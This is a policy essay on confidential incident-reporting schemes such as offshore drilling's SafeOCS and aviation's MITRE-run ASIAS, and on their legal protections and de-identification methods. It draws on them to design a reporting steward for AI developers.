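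Operators reported 1,129 well-control failures in 2017, the programme's first full year. They reported 995 in 2019, 633 in 2020 and 389 in 2021. Crews found most of these failures during maintenance or testing, and only one in the five years to 2021 caused a fluid leak from a well. Drilling also slowed, and some operators may have become less diligent about reporting, so the decline does not necessarily mean that equipment became more reliable. *Latest Updates* (2026), the programme's news page, summarises a BTS report on 2017 that adjusted for activity. Reports per 1,000 days of blowout-preventer use fell from 122.3 in 2016 to 59.8 in 2017, though the equipment seems unlikely to have become twice as reliable in a year.

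Reporting was uneven between companies too. In 2017 four operators sent in 82 percent of the well-control reports but drilled only 33 percent of the new wells. Deepwater wells use more complex equipment, which may explain some of the difference. When a failure forced a crew to pull up the blowout preventer unexpectedly, BSEE expected a root cause analysis. The follow-up documents showed only 12 of the 18 components involved in such cases that year going ashore to the manufacturer or a third party for examination.

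For production valves, BTS could estimate how many failures went unreported, because other sources, such as the violations that BSEE inspectors write up, also reveal failures. Operators reported 225 valve failures in 2019 and 101 in 2020. BTS estimated that they left out almost 35 percent of all failures in 2019 and more than 41 percent in 2020, which would put the 2020 total at about 170. Every operator had a legal duty to report, and CIPSEA protected the reports, so fear of disclosure cannot be the whole explanation for the missing ones. Some may be due to ordinary neglect, or to disagreement about what counts as a failure.

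The mandatory reports nonetheless have clear advantages. They cover specific parts, so BTS can relate the number of failures to the number of wells or days of use, and they include causes and follow-up. In January 2026 BTS published a special study of one type of subsurface safety valve, based on failures from 2017 to 2024 and information from the manufacturers. It grouped valves from different makers by design, so that an engineer could see whether similar models shared a weakness. The study is more directly useful to valve designers than a count of the industry's accidents, though BTS does not report that it led to any redesign.

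ISD covers what the mandatory reports leave out, such as a fall, a misread procedure or a shackle that nearly hit someone. The National Academies would like to see more failures traced to management as well as to worn parts, and a company's own investigation might do that. But BTS sees the findings only if the company investigates, writes them down and chooses to share them.

### What BSEE gives up

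Suppose ISD receives six reports in a year of gas leaks on one ageing platform. BTS can see which platform it is but cannot tell BSEE, so BSEE's inspectors may visit a safer one instead. If the old platform then catches fire, BSEE will have paid for data that might have prevented it.

Secrecy makes sense for the voluntary reports because the company would probably not have reported the leaks to anyone outside without it, so BSEE loses no information. BSEE also still has its inspections and its own incident reports, and the company still has good reason to fix the leaks.

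The argument is weaker for the mandatory reports, because BSEE could order operators to send those directly to it. In September 2022, BSEE (2022) proposed to do so for well-control equipment and to end the option of reporting to a third party such as BTS, arguing that it would receive the reports sooner. Several industry associations, including the National Ocean Industries Association (NOIA, 2022), objected to the proposed changes in that part of the rule. Another public comment, *Response to the proposed 2023 Well Control Rule* (2022), credited CIPSEA with allowing trust between the industry and the government "to survive and flourish". According to that comment, BTS already notified BSEE when an operator had submitted a report, so BSEE knew who was reporting even if it did not know what they had written.

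BSEE's final rule of 2023 required operators to send failure data both to a designated third party and to BSEE. CIPSEA still protects the copy that BTS holds, but this does little for an operator if BSEE has the same information. A drop in reporting after 2023 that changes in drilling didn't explain would suggest that secrecy had mattered. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to revise the rule again. The proposal would, in BSEE's words, "clarify the submittal requirements for failure data" and, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*, give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start analysing a failure.

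So although BSEE cannot change CIPSEA, it can decide whether a mandatory report goes only to the agency that CIPSEA covers.

### What happened to individual reports

SafeOCS began as a scheme much like ASRS. A worker would fill in a form in about 15 minutes, and an expert would telephone anyone who agreed to an interview. BTS expected up to two reports a day, or 730 a year, and thought about 30 percent of the workers who reported would agree to an interview.

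Industry associations objected to this from the beginning. In 2014 they argued that companies should do the reporting, partly because workers would not understand "contributing factors". BTS answered that its own experts would analyse the causes, and that a company might pass on only what it considered significant. Two commenters also wanted BTS to notify a facility whenever someone reported a near miss there. BTS refused to do this without the reporter's consent, because the company might identify the reporter and retaliate.

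By July 2018, however, Collia and Pittman were telling the industry that "only companies report". They were describing reports required by regulation, so a few workers may still have used the voluntary form, but individual reporting had not become central to the scheme. BTS had warned that such schemes in aviation and rail took several years to attract many reports, and SafeOCS turned to company data after about three years.

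The workers also had less to gain than those in the schemes that lasted. An American pilot who writes to ASRS may avoid a suspension, and a British track worker who calls CIRAS gets a written answer from the company. SafeOCS offered to keep an offshore worker's report secret and include it in published statistics. A worker who wanted the company to fix a broken ladder would have had to let BTS reveal the report, and a supervisor on the platform might easily have guessed who wrote it.

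### Money and the position in 2026

BTS operates SafeOCS independently, but according to the 2015 filing, BSEE reimburses it for the cost. CIPSEA prevents BSEE from reading the reports but not from ending the agreement. BTS therefore has a reason to keep BSEE satisfied, and BSEE's support depends on its budget and each administration's priorities. Charging companies a subscription, as CIRAS does, would spread the cost but make BTS dependent on the firms whose data it analyses.

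ISD appears to have been interrupted once already. Federal agencies need the budget office's approval before they collect information from the public. According to OMB.report, ISD's approval expired in November 2021, and the office did not reinstate it until March 2023. Some work continued during the gap, when BTS opened the dashboard and briefed participating companies.

ISD still exists in 2026, and BTS's *About ISD* invites every company on the Outer Continental Shelf to join. But SafeOCS now seems to focus mostly on the mandatory reports. The last item on the news page that is only about ISD dates from July 2024, when staff from both agencies gave a talk on dropped objects. In August 2025 BTS described monthly updates to the dashboards for well-control equipment and valves, but did not mention ISD's.

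On 27 April 2026 BTS announced that it would ask the budget office to renew its approval for ISD, and it took public comments until 26 June (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection*, 2026). It is separately seeking renewal for the mandatory reports. On 1 June it also asked the public to help evaluate the usefulness of everything it publishes, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *Request for Information* (2026).

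## Pooling airlines' own records: MITRE and ASIAS

SafeOCS receives reports only of events that somebody noticed, whereas airliners carry recorders that log altitude, speed and flap settings throughout a flight. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in October 2007, pools these recordings with crews' reports and other data. The non-profit MITRE analyses the pooled data. The FAA pays MITRE but sees only results that do not identify an airline.

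Fatal crashes had become rare in the United States by 2007. McCollum writes in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article on MITRE's website, that the government and the airlines had spent ten years studying the causes of accidents together and needed a way to find hazards that had not yet caused one.

### What goes into the pool

Many airlines download their aircraft's recordings and search them for signs of trouble, which the FAA calls flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). *ASIAS Data Analysis Insights*, a set of MITRE slides (Melby, 2009), describes recordings of more than 400 measurements, some taken 64 times a second. Software searches the recordings for events such as a stall warning or an approach that was too fast.

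A recording cannot show why the crew did something, so MITRE looks for the reasons in the reports that pilots, mechanics and other staff send to their employers' safety programmes. Those programmes also supply most of the reports to ASRS. In the earlier example of the wrong altitude, the recorder would have logged the climb, and the first officer's report could have explained it.

MITRE adds radar tracks, weather records, terrain maps and air traffic controllers' own reports. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) quotes Tim Logan, a safety director at Southwest Airlines, on why this helps. Southwest's own recordings showed that a cockpit alarm had warned of a possible collision, but not what the other aircraft was. Radar data could show whether it was another airliner or, say, a private plane from a nearby training field.

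The data are messy because sensors fail, different aircraft types measure the same thing differently, and crews write in jargon and abbreviations. Airlines also sort their reports under different headings, which MITRE translates into a common list of 29 main types of event. Logan warned that the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events, so analysts use the reports mainly for long-term trends and explanations.

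### Where the data sit

Airlines remove identifying details from their records before MITRE sees them. According to Melby, they delete the pilots' names, the flight number and the aircraft's registration from crew reports, and change the date to the first of the month.

In 2009, each member airline kept its data on its own ASIAS server, which was connected to a private network. MITRE's analysts remotely ran a query across the servers and merged the results at MITRE, but kept no local copies of the data. An airline that lost confidence in the scheme could presumably have disconnected its server.

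This arrangement protected airlines well but limited what analysts could learn. Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS for the FAA, told Rosenkrans that he would have liked to match each crew report to the recording of the same flight, but "that's not going to happen with de-identified data". An analyst with a report dated only to the month might have had to choose among hundreds of possible flights.

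By 2015 MITRE was storing data itself. Jeff Mittelman, an engineer there, told the Flight Safety Foundation that business-jet operators, whom ASIAS was then recruiting, sent their data to MITRE, which kept them secure and checked their quality. The airlines' arrangement was changing too. According to ASIAS's own history, members agreed that year to let analysts combine different records of the same flight. Without that agreement, a 2021 study of faulty signals from instrument landing systems would not have been possible. The drawback is that records are more revealing when analysts can match them to a single flight.

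Operators enrol through MITRE, not the FAA, by signing a memorandum of understanding. Mittelman argued that nobody can obtain the data from the FAA through a freedom-of-information request, because the FAA does not possess them. Members may use what they learn only for safety, not for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes, and may not discuss it on social media. According to ASIAS, each operator still owns whatever it submits, and no other participant can access it directly.

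BTS can threaten analysts with prison if they leak SafeOCS data. MITRE relies more on these agreements, though a federal statute also protects some ASIAS material from disclosure.

### Who decides what to study

MITRE does not choose its own topics. For most of the scheme's life, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approved every analysis. The board sent the findings on commercial flights to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), the joint government and industry group that had been studying accidents since the late 1990s. CAST decides whether anyone should act, and publishes its recommendations as voluntary "safety enhancements".

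In 2024 ASIAS became part of a wider body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which now guards against misuse of the data. A working group first evaluates a suspected hazard, and another team then decides whether to enter it in a national register and study it further.

This gives airlines and unions some protection against an FAA that might want to search for violations, but requests can also wait a long time. A review ordered by Congress found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2021).

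FAA inspectors get very little from ASIAS. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported only about 70 FAA accounts with access to confidential material, mostly for people who sat on the board, CAST or a study team. In a survey of inspectors and analysts who oversee airlines, 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS said that seeing national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised to share such trends by 2010, then moved the date to 2015, but inspectors still did not have them in 2021.

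Airlines share their raw data on the understanding that their inspectors won't see it. It is less clear why inspectors shouldn't know about a national trend, such as a certain type of aircraft often landing too fast. One reason may be that if only two or three airlines fly that type, an inspector could guess whose flights produced the trend.

### From a false alarm to a new procedure

ASIAS calls an in-depth investigation of one topic a directed study. The first was about the cockpit system that sounds a "Terrain, Terrain" warning when an aircraft seems about to fly into the ground. The system is meant to prevent crashes like that of TWA Flight 514.

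Pilots had been telling their employers that the alarm kept sounding on approaches to airports near mountains when the aircraft was in no danger. Such false alarms are a hazard because crews learn to ignore them. Logan said some Southwest crews had decided to carry on without responding.

Analysts collected reports of such alarms from several databases going back to 1981 and looked for common causes. They also combined flight recordings with other data to see where the alarms occurred. They found a recognisable pattern near Oakland, California, and the FAA then searched for it at every American airport certified for airline service.

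The study found several causes:

- Many aircraft had old warning software or lacked satellite positioning, so the system misjudged how close the ground was.
- Controllers steered arriving aircraft along varying paths, some of which passed near high ground.
- Some of the FAA's minimum vectoring altitudes were badly designed. These are the lowest altitudes to which a controller may direct an aircraft in each sector of airspace, and they are supposed to keep it at least 1,000 or 2,000 feet above obstacles.

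Don Gunther, a Continental Airlines vice president who co-chaired both CAST and the ASIAS board, said that airlines studying their own alarms would not have found the problem with the altitudes. United was in a similar position in 1974, when it had only a single report. Only the FAA could change the altitudes.

CAST adopted its response in August 2009. The FAA was to re-examine the altitudes at a list of priority airports within a year and make any changes within two. According to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018), the work needed the equivalent of two full-time staff and is complete. Airlines were to update their warning software and install satellite positioning, which CAST had recommended once before.

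Airlines and the FAA also developed new approaches that use satellite navigation to take aircraft around high ground on the same path each time. One airline led the work at each airport and applied for FAA approval, and a trade association then told the other airlines they could use the procedure. This took much longer than the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had planned, and its *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018) moves the deadline for the new approaches from February 2011 to December 2014. Between August 2013 and August 2014, 32 airports still had at least three alarms and a rate above 5 alarms per 100,000 flights.

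CAST had intended to continue until every airport fell below one of those two limits for two consecutive rounds of data. Instead, it closed the work in August 2017 because alarms had decreased at all the airports it was monitoring. In 2009 an FAA official had predicted that the measures could eliminate more than 98 percent of the false alarms. CAST did not say how close the measures came to that figure, and some of the decrease probably came from airlines replacing old aircraft.

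Pilots' complaints started the search, and the pooled data produced a list of faulty altitudes to correct. By 2013, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, CAST had identified 76 safety enhancements since 2007, five of which resulted from confidential ASIAS data. CAST's first enhancement based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident, came in 2014.

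The second directed study was harder to act on. Analysts plotted 38,100 alarms telling pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, from about 3 million flights. Many occurred where airports have parallel runways close together or where private planes and helicopters share the airspace, and the FAA could not easily move the runways or the other traffic. At Denver, after about a decade of work, the FAA adopted a slightly angled approach to one runway, which keeps arriving aircraft further from those landing on the runway beside it.

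### Comparing an airline with the average

Suppose an airline has reduced its unstable approaches from 12 to 8 per 1,000 flights. (An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high shortly before landing.) Its managers can see the improvement, but not whether 8 is good. If the average across all airlines is 15, they might turn to another problem, but if it is 6, they still have work to do.

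MITRE can give the airlines the average, or *benchmark*, without showing them any competitor's figure. The airlines first had to agree on what to count. ASIAS analysts and 22 airlines settled on criteria for the last 500 feet of an approach. These include descending faster than 1,500 feet per minute and flying more than 30 knots above the reference landing speed, each for at least three seconds. Each airline calculates its own rate by these definitions and compares it with the rate for the whole group.

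Southwest was among the first airlines to receive benchmarks, in 2009, and found them harder to use than it expected. Airlines fly different aircraft to different airports, so an airline that serves many mountain towns may have more terrain alarms however well its pilots fly. An airline new to flight monitoring may also fail to discard false alarms, which inflate the shared average. Southwest's staff spent much of their time checking that they were measuring the same thing as the other airlines.

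The average hides each airline's rate only if enough airlines contribute. If the pool had only two airlines of equal size, the one with a rate of 8 could work out from an average of 6 that its rival's rate was 4.

Small operators gain the most from the comparison because they have so little data of their own. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the business aviation association's safety committee, told the Flight Safety Foundation that 1,000 flights a year would be a lot for a company with its own jets. That is too few to learn much about rare events. With ASIAS data, he could work out which runways at Chicago Midway had the highest risk of an overrun.

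### How many airlines joined

Four airlines agreed to share data in October 2007, according to McCollum, and 46 were doing so 15 years later, covering more than 99 percent of US airline operations. Sources differ on the starting figure. Seven airlines signed agreements in 2007 according to ASIAS's history, and MITRE inherited 11 when it took over the system according to the 2013 audit.

The later figures agree better, with 22 airlines in August 2009, 44 in 2013 and 41 in September 2020. Mergers explain at least some of the departures. In July 2026 ASIAS's home page listed 45 commercial airlines, 161 private and on-demand operators and 17 helicopter operators. Joining is free, and members get studies and benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing everyone aboard, the FAA also urged airlines to set up the monitoring and reporting programmes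 that supply ASIAS's data.

As with SafeOCS, membership overstates how much information the steward has. The 44 airlines that belonged to ASIAS in 2013 accounted for 95 percent of operations, but only 24 of them were sending flight recordings, which covered about 41 percent. Some aircraft were too old to equip. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

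### Is MITRE neutral?

MITRE has run the FAA's federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for aviation since 1990. It renewed the contract in January 2022 and will hold it through 2030. In its announcement, MITRE describes the center as "free from organizational conflicts of interest". MITRE does not compete with airlines or sell them aircraft, and like NASA and BTS it cannot punish anyone. But the FAA is its customer, so both airlines and the public have reason to worry.

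Airlines might fear that MITRE would quietly pass their data to the FAA. In 2015 an FAA official said no member had ever left because of misuse of data, and Charbonneau said there had never been a breach, but both were recruiting members at the time. The audits are better evidence, because the auditors had no reason to make the scheme look good and their complaint was that the FAA's inspectors saw too little. Nearly all the large airlines have also stayed, though they are free to withdraw.

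The public might worry instead that MITRE would go easy on the FAA. The terrain study is reassuring, since it found fault with the FAA's altitudes and the FAA agreed to correct them. But that correction took only two people's time. A finding that the FAA should allow fewer flights into a busy airport would be a harder test of MITRE's independence. MITRE also advises the FAA on how to run the airspace, so its safety analysts may have to examine procedures their colleagues helped design.

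Outsiders can check very little of this, because they do not see the requests that the board turned down and most findings stay among the members. The published findings reveal little about individual operators. For example, ASIAS's *Low Altitude Safety Events* (2024) is a single page on recent trends in terrain alarms that names no airline or airport. Good data also do not guarantee action. After the 2025 crash, the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had failed to act on the data it had.

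MITRE's position may be changing. McCollum writes that the FAA plans to modernise and migrate the system, and that MITRE's "new role" is still taking shape. According to ASIAS, development of the new version began in 2025 and MITRE is still its prime partner. If the raw data ever moved to FAA-controlled computers, Mittelman's argument about freedom-of-information requests would no longer hold, and airlines would have to trust the FAA's promises much more than they do now. Anyone considering MITRE as a steward for AI developers' reports should therefore ask who will pay it and who will own the servers.

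### Copies of the model

Asia had no single regulator to sponsor such a scheme. Singapore's aviation authority commissioned a feasibility study from MITRE in 2013, and in 2017 Singapore, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines agreed to pay for a three-year trial. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent advocacy group, wrote the rules for sharing data, and MITRE did the analysis. According to MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety*, the trial began with the risk of midair collisions. Analysts used reports from the governments, data that airlines had given to their trade association, and aircraft positions that MITRE had licensed from commercial suppliers. They found that close encounters were more common near the borders between countries, which no one country's data would have shown as clearly.

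MITRE also applied the model to health care. In 2012 it helped the US health department launch the Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership, in which government agencies and private insurers give their data to a third party that looks for fraud. A clinic that bills two insurers for the same hour of a doctor's time might look honest to each insurer, but not to someone who sees both bills. MITRE acted as the third party and claims that its analyses helped the partners save hundreds of millions of dollars.

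Sharing data is an easier bargain for insurers than for airlines, because insurers hand over evidence of other people's wrongdoing rather than their own mistakes, and they get money back. They therefore have less reason to fear the law enforcement agencies that also belong to the partnership. Carmakers are more like airlines, because they compete with one another and the data concern their own products. In 2018 several of them agreed with the US road safety regulator to let MITRE combine crash records with details of their vehicles, beginning with a study of how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes.

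## Shielding reports from lawsuits, disclosure requests and antitrust claims

The FAA cannot release airline records that only MITRE holds. But if passengers sue an airline after an accident, their lawyers can ask a court to make the airline hand over its safety reports, and they may try to get them from MITRE too. MITRE's agreements with its members are private contracts, which do not bind a court. A reporting scheme like this can also face freedom-of-information requests, subpoenas from regulators and charges of collusion, and a law that protects it from one of these threats may not protect it from the others.

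### Demands from plaintiffs

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A party can refuse if a document is *privileged*, as letters to its lawyer usually are. American hospitals have a privilege for safety reports under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can report errors to a patient safety organisation, a body on an official list kept by the US health department, which analyses the reports and suggests improvements. The privilege covers three kinds of "patient safety work product":

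- material that the hospital puts together for the organisation and does report;
- material that the organisation itself produces;
- material that shows the hospital's own deliberations or analysis while it collects and studies information for such reports.

The third kind is privileged even if the hospital never sends it. The Act does not cover original records, such as medical records and bills, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety system. It also allows states to require their own reports.

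A surgeon's lawsuit tested the limits of the privilege. Tara Loux lost her job after making surgical errors and sued her former employers, BayCare, for discrimination. She wanted its files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. When BayCare received a safety complaint, a coordinator opened a "quality file" that described the event and recorded department heads' opinions of the doctor's work. The more serious cases went to another department, which reported to a patient safety organisation. BayCare admitted that it also used the files for risk management and internal reviews. The trial judge ruled that these other uses removed the privilege.

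The federal appeals court for the region disagreed. In *In re BayCare Medical Group*, Brasher (2024) found that the Act does not require a document to serve only one purpose. The health department's rule lets a hospital use privileged files internally for any purpose, including discipline. BayCare had also met Florida's reporting requirements with documents kept outside the safety database. The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider, and he found the files privileged after reading them in private, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

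This ruling matters to any steward because firms investigate close calls mainly to fix their own problems, so a privilege limited to documents written solely for the steward would protect very little. But the ruling also lets a hospital use a file to discipline a doctor and then withhold the file from her when she sues.

The Florida Supreme Court had narrowed the privilege in 2017, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. A patient suing for malpractice wanted the hospital's reports of adverse incidents, which Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see. The trial court ordered the hospital to produce them and an appeals court reversed, but the Supreme Court sided with the patient, according to HealthDay's *Supreme court rules patient safety data subject to litigation* (2017). The court reasoned that the federal Act does not override state record-keeping and reporting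 duties, including the duty created by this constitutional right. It held that a hospital could not avoid that duty by putting the reports in a particular database.

Brasher distinguished the two cases because Loux, unlike the patient in *Charles*, had not claimed a right under state law to see the files. But a federal trial court in Florida has since held that the Act overrides the state's constitutional right, according to Smith Hulsey & Busey, a law firm that filed a brief for the health systems. State courts do not have to follow that decision, so a Florida hospital's protection may depend on which court hears the case. Congress could have reduced this uncertainty by stating in the Act how it applies to state laws that give patients access to records.

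A ruling that wrongly orders disclosure is also hard to repair, because the plaintiff's lawyer will already have seen the report. The appeals court intervened before trial in Loux's case for this reason. Florida's appeals courts do the same, as the Florida First District Court of Appeal explained in *Tallahassee Memorial v Wiles*.

### What plaintiffs can still find out

Suppose a surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient, and the hospital, in its analysis, traces the error to a new roster that had one nurse counting sponges for two operating rooms. The patient's lawyer probably cannot get the analysis, but can get the medical chart and the X-ray and ask the nurse under oath what happened and how many rooms the nurse was covering.

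Brasher likewise pointed out that Loux could still question the people who made the decisions and request ordinary records. The fact that an incident happened is not privileged. Under the Act, reporting information that also exists outside the safety system does not make it privileged. Otherwise a hospital could hide any embarrassing record by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

If AI developers had a similar privilege, a plaintiff could still demand the server logs that show what an AI agent did, but the developer could withhold the explanation it gave the steward of why its controls had failed. The developer could still be sued over the incident, but reporting it would not make its legal position much worse.

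A firm can also lose the privilege by using it selectively. If BayCare quoted its quality files to show that the other doctors had better records than Loux, it might have to let her see those files.

### Freedom-of-information requests

A private steward can largely avoid FOIA requests by giving the government only findings that identify nobody, as MITRE does. When an agency itself receives the reports, it needs an exemption. SafeOCS has one through CIPSEA, and the FAA has one for some aviation reports under 14 CFR Part 193, which it adopted in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

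Part 193 rests on a statute, 49 U.S.C. § 40123, which refers to FOIA's exemption for records that another law keeps secret. Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* reproduces it. The statute bars the FAA, and any agency or third party to which the FAA passes the information, from disclosing voluntary safety reports once the FAA's administrator has made certain findings. In practice, an airline or somebody else proposes a reporting programme, or the FAA draws one up itself. As eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* explains, the FAA then has to find that:

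1. people provide the information voluntarily;
2. it concerns safety or security;
3. disclosing it would discourage people from providing more;
4. receiving it helps the FAA with its safety and security work;
5. withholding it is consistent with that work.

If the FAA makes these findings, it issues an order designating the information as protected. Airlines then know before they report anything that the FAA will refuse a FOIA request for it. FOIA also has a general exemption for confidential commercial information, which might cover many incident reports. But a company relying on it may have to argue about particular documents after somebody has asked for them.

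Part 193 does not cover reports that the law requires. It also lets the FAA disclose protected information for a criminal investigation or to correct a danger that would otherwise continue, according to the full text in Lexaris' *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*. Its definition of "agency" leaves out Congress and the federal courts, so the rule might not stop a congressional committee or a judge from obtaining a report. The rule restricts disclosure only by the FAA and those it shares the information with, so a plaintiff can still ask the airline for its own copy. The FAA can also still read the report and act on it unless another rule prevents this.

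### Subpoenas from regulators

A regulator that suspects a violation may order a steward to hand over reports. The best protection is a statute that forbids this. CIPSEA provides that protection for SafeOCS, and the Patient Safety Act's privilege also applies to subpoenas from government agencies. The Act has an exception for criminal cases, but a judge must first examine the material in private and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

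A second method lets the regulator have the report but forbids it to use the report against the person who sent it. The FAA's regulation on ASRS reports works this way.

A third way to protect reports is to avoid keeping information that others might demand. NASA returns the identity strip to the pilot, so a subpoena to NASA would not reveal the pilot's name. The steward has to set its deletion schedule in advance and follow it routinely, because destroying records after a demand arrives may be a crime.

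A private steward without statutory protection is in a weaker position. It can promise to warn a firm about any subpoena so that the firm can object, but it must comply if a court enforces the subpoena. A developer deciding whether to report to such a steward should probably assume that a determined regulator could eventually read any identifiable material the steward still holds.

Whatever protection the steward's copy has, a regulator can still go directly to the firm. It can inspect the firm's original records or demand its own copy of the reports, as BSEE did with offshore equipment failures.

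### Charges of collusion

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but rivals that know one another's future prices or release dates can coordinate without making an explicit deal. An airline's report of a bad landing contains little such information, but an AI developer's report could contain a lot, for example if it described a failure in a model planned for release in March.

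A third party can remove a model's release date from a developer's report and tell rivals only what went wrong. The rivals never see the original report, and each firm decides for itself how to respond. This makes it harder to claim that the firms are using safety as a pretext for collusion, but involving a third party does not make collusion legal. If the third party passed along release dates, or got all the developers to agree to delay their models, it would be helping them coordinate.

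For about thirty years, companies had a fairly clear standard for sharing data through a third party. It came from policy statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first issued in 1993. These described "safety zones", types of conduct that the agencies would not normally challenge. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Withdraws "Safety Zones" for Information Exchanges* mentions one for doctors who gave buyers of health care medical data that did not include prices. The best-known zone covered surveys of prices and wages that met these conditions:

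- a third party managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25 percent of a statistic.

The results also had to be aggregated enough to hide each provider's figures. If six firms contributed and one accounted for 30 percent of the total, the statistic fell outside the zone. Sharing it could still be legal, but the firms could no longer count on the agencies not to challenge it. An urgent warning about last week's incident would have failed the three-month condition.

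Companies in many other industries designed their exchanges around these conditions, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023) and JD Supra. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* reports that the department called them "overly permissive" on information sharing, and criticises it for leaving too little guidance. A department official had argued in a speech that technology had undercut each part of the safety zone, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. For instance, pricing software may be able to extract useful information from old or combined figures. This objection applies much more strongly to sharing prices than to sharing accounts of accidents.

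In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began work on a replacement in February 2026, when they invited comments on several topics, including data sharing. Two months later the Justice Department's then acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

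In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* also describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies'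 attempts to steal from them. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Amodei and Lehane may have been talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, compares sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress passed a law on sharing cyberattack information the next year. Agreements about release dates or the pace of development are riskier because they could limit what companies produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing statutes only partly protect such agreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's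 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

A steward that only collected past incidents and published the lessons would therefore probably not need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any AI developer with a concern. The steward could also ask the division for a business review letter, in which the division states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. But state authorities and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a court might find the letter persuasive but would not have to follow it.

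### A checklist before the first report

A steward can arrange some of these protections itself, but others need a legislature or a regulator.

1. **A privilege in civil lawsuits.** The statute should cover the firm's own analysis as well as the steward's copy, allow the firm to use that analysis internally, and state which conflicting state laws it overrides.
2. **An answer to freedom-of-information requests.** Either no government agency holds identifiable reports, or a statute exempts them as a class.
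3. **Limits on regulators.** A binding rule should prevent them from obtaining the reports or from using them against the firm, with any exceptions for crimes and accidents written down in advance.
4. **A plan for subpoenas.** The steward needs a lawyer, a duty to warn the affected firm, and a deletion schedule that it already follows.
5. **Separate files.** Firms should keep original logs and compulsory reports outside the confidential system, so that a demand for those does not expose the rest.
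6. **A membership agreement.** It should limit the use of the data to safety, keep prices and release plans out of what members receive, and leave each firm to make its own decisions.
7. **Publication rules.** These should set a minimum number of contributors, a maximum share for any one firm and a normal delay, with a separate procedure for urgent warnings.
8. **An antitrust review.** The steward should describe the whole arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter before any data move.

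## Removing identities when only a few firms report

Legal protections cover the reports a steward holds, but they do not help a firm that readers can recognise in what the steward publishes. ASRS can usually hide a pilot among hundreds of crews. A steward for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, might have only six members, and everyone in the industry would know who they were.

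Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish figures about an industry with a few large companies. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's current guidance for UK government statisticians, calls anyone who identifies a business from published figures an "intruder", even if they do it by accident. A firm in a small random sample has some protection, because an intruder may not know whether it took part. But business surveys generally include all the larger firms, so those firms lose this protection, as the six developers would.

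### The standard tools

A steward could borrow five methods from these agencies:

- *Deleting direct identifiers* means removing names, registration numbers and anything else that points straight to a firm.
- *Generalising* means replacing an exact date or place with a broader one, as airlines did with the dates on their ASIAS reports.
- A *minimum cell count* is the smallest number of contributors that a published figure (a "cell" in a table) may have.
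- A *dominance rule* stops the agency from publishing a figure if one or two firms account for too much of it.
- *Delay* makes the figures less useful to competitors.

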